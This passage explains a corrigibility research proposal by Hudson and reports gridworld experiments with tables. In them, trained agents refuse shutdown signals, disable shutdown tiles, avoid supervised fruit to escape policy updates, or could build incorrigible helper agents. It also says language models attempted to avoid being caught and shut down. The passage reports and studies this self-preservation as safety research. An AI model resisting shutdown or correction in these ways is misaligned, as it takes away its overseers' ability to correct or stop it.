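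If the critic mixes up the two cases, the old problem returns. Suppose its estimate for the direct route is a weighted average of 9 for refusing and 4.5 for accepting. If accepting has more than 20% of the weight, the estimate falls below 8.1 and the courier takes the detour. The critic might also steer the agent towards actions with more predictable results. Hudson would prevent this by making two critics compete, so that neither gains from the choice of action.

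A further problem is that a courier could accept every update itself but first build a helper that accepts none. Hudson extends the transformation by letting the agent refuse updates to its helpers too and by penalising the creation of agents that aren't corrigible. The penalty must exceed the largest possible difference between two old action-values. The courier's values lie between 0 and 10, so a penalty above 10 is enough.

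This extension assumes a known list of actions that create incorrigible agents. Hudson doesn't give a general definition of creating an agent, but suggests that for now the list could contain actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties applies here, because the agent may find ways to create helpers that aren't on the list.

### The gridworld experiments

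Hudson's preprint, revised in August 2026, includes two experiments with small neural networks. The first extends a test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). To reach a target worth 32, an agent has to cross two tiles, each of which has a 90% chance of sending a shutdown signal. The agent can refuse the signal from one tile, which is a designated channel, but not the signal from the other. Each tile has its own button that disables it. The agent is meant to accept shutdown from the designated channel and disable only the other tile.

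Hudson compared five kinds of agent. One had an ordinary goal, two had an ordinary goal plus a reward for accepting shutdown (2 for one agent, 128 for the other), one couldn't refuse shutdown, and one had the transformed goal with δ = 8. All five first practised on 512 episodes in which they took good routes while refusing shutdown, and then trained on 1,024 episodes of their own. He repeated this with 64 random seeds. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each agent showed each behaviour. The first number is for tests with both tiles active, and the second is for tests with only the designated tile active.

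| Agent | Accepted shutdown | Refused the signal | Disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformed goal | 89 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| ordinary goal | 6 / 8 | 78 / 86 | 11 / 0 |
| reward of 2 | 6 / 8 | 78 / 84 | 11 / 0 |
| reward of 128 | 9 / 9 | 75 / 83 | 11 / 0 |
| unable to refuse | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 63 / 80 |

The agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown about as often as they could, given that the signal comes only 90% of the time. They also reached the target in every run when neither tile was active or when only the undesignated one was. The agents that couldn't refuse mostly disabled the designated tile, as the theory predicts.

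The comparison with the reward of 128 is less informative. Accepting shutdown is worth four times as much to this agent as reaching the target, so it should accept and, if no signal comes, keep stepping back onto the tile until one does. The trained agents mostly refused shutdown and didn't keep returning to the tile. They had practised refusing and, it seems, didn't train long enough to find the better policy. Their low acceptance rate is therefore evidence of how hard the optimal policy was to learn, rather than of which actions the goal makes optimal.

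In the second experiment, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. Some unripe fruits are supervised, and picking one sends an update signal 90% of the time. An agent that accepts the update switches to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. Hudson trained each kind of agent with 32 seeds and tested it in 1,024 random environments per seed, with fruit on 60%, 40% or 20% of the available tiles.

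| Agent | Accepted an update, 60% fruit | 40% fruit | 20% fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformed goal, δ = 2 | 97.7% | 98.2% | 95.0% |
| reward of 64 for accepting | 96.4% | 88.0% | 74.4% |
| unable to refuse | 30.0% | 47.9% | 64.5% |
| ordinary goal | 5.1% | 5.0% | 5.1% |

The agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit. Where fruit was most common, they picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruits, compared with 7.82 for agents with an ordinary goal. They also picked a third fewer ripe fruits, so by avoiding the update they lost reward unrelated to it.

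Where fruit was plentiful, the large reward for accepting worked almost as well as the transformation. Elsewhere, agents trained with this reward accepted fewer updates, which Hudson attributes to the reward being rare during training. They often ignored a ripe fruit next to them to look for a supervised one, but they didn't learn the optimal behavior, which was to go straight for the update. Hudson also found that describing a transformed goal in language models' prompts greatly reduced their attempts to avoid being caught and shut down.
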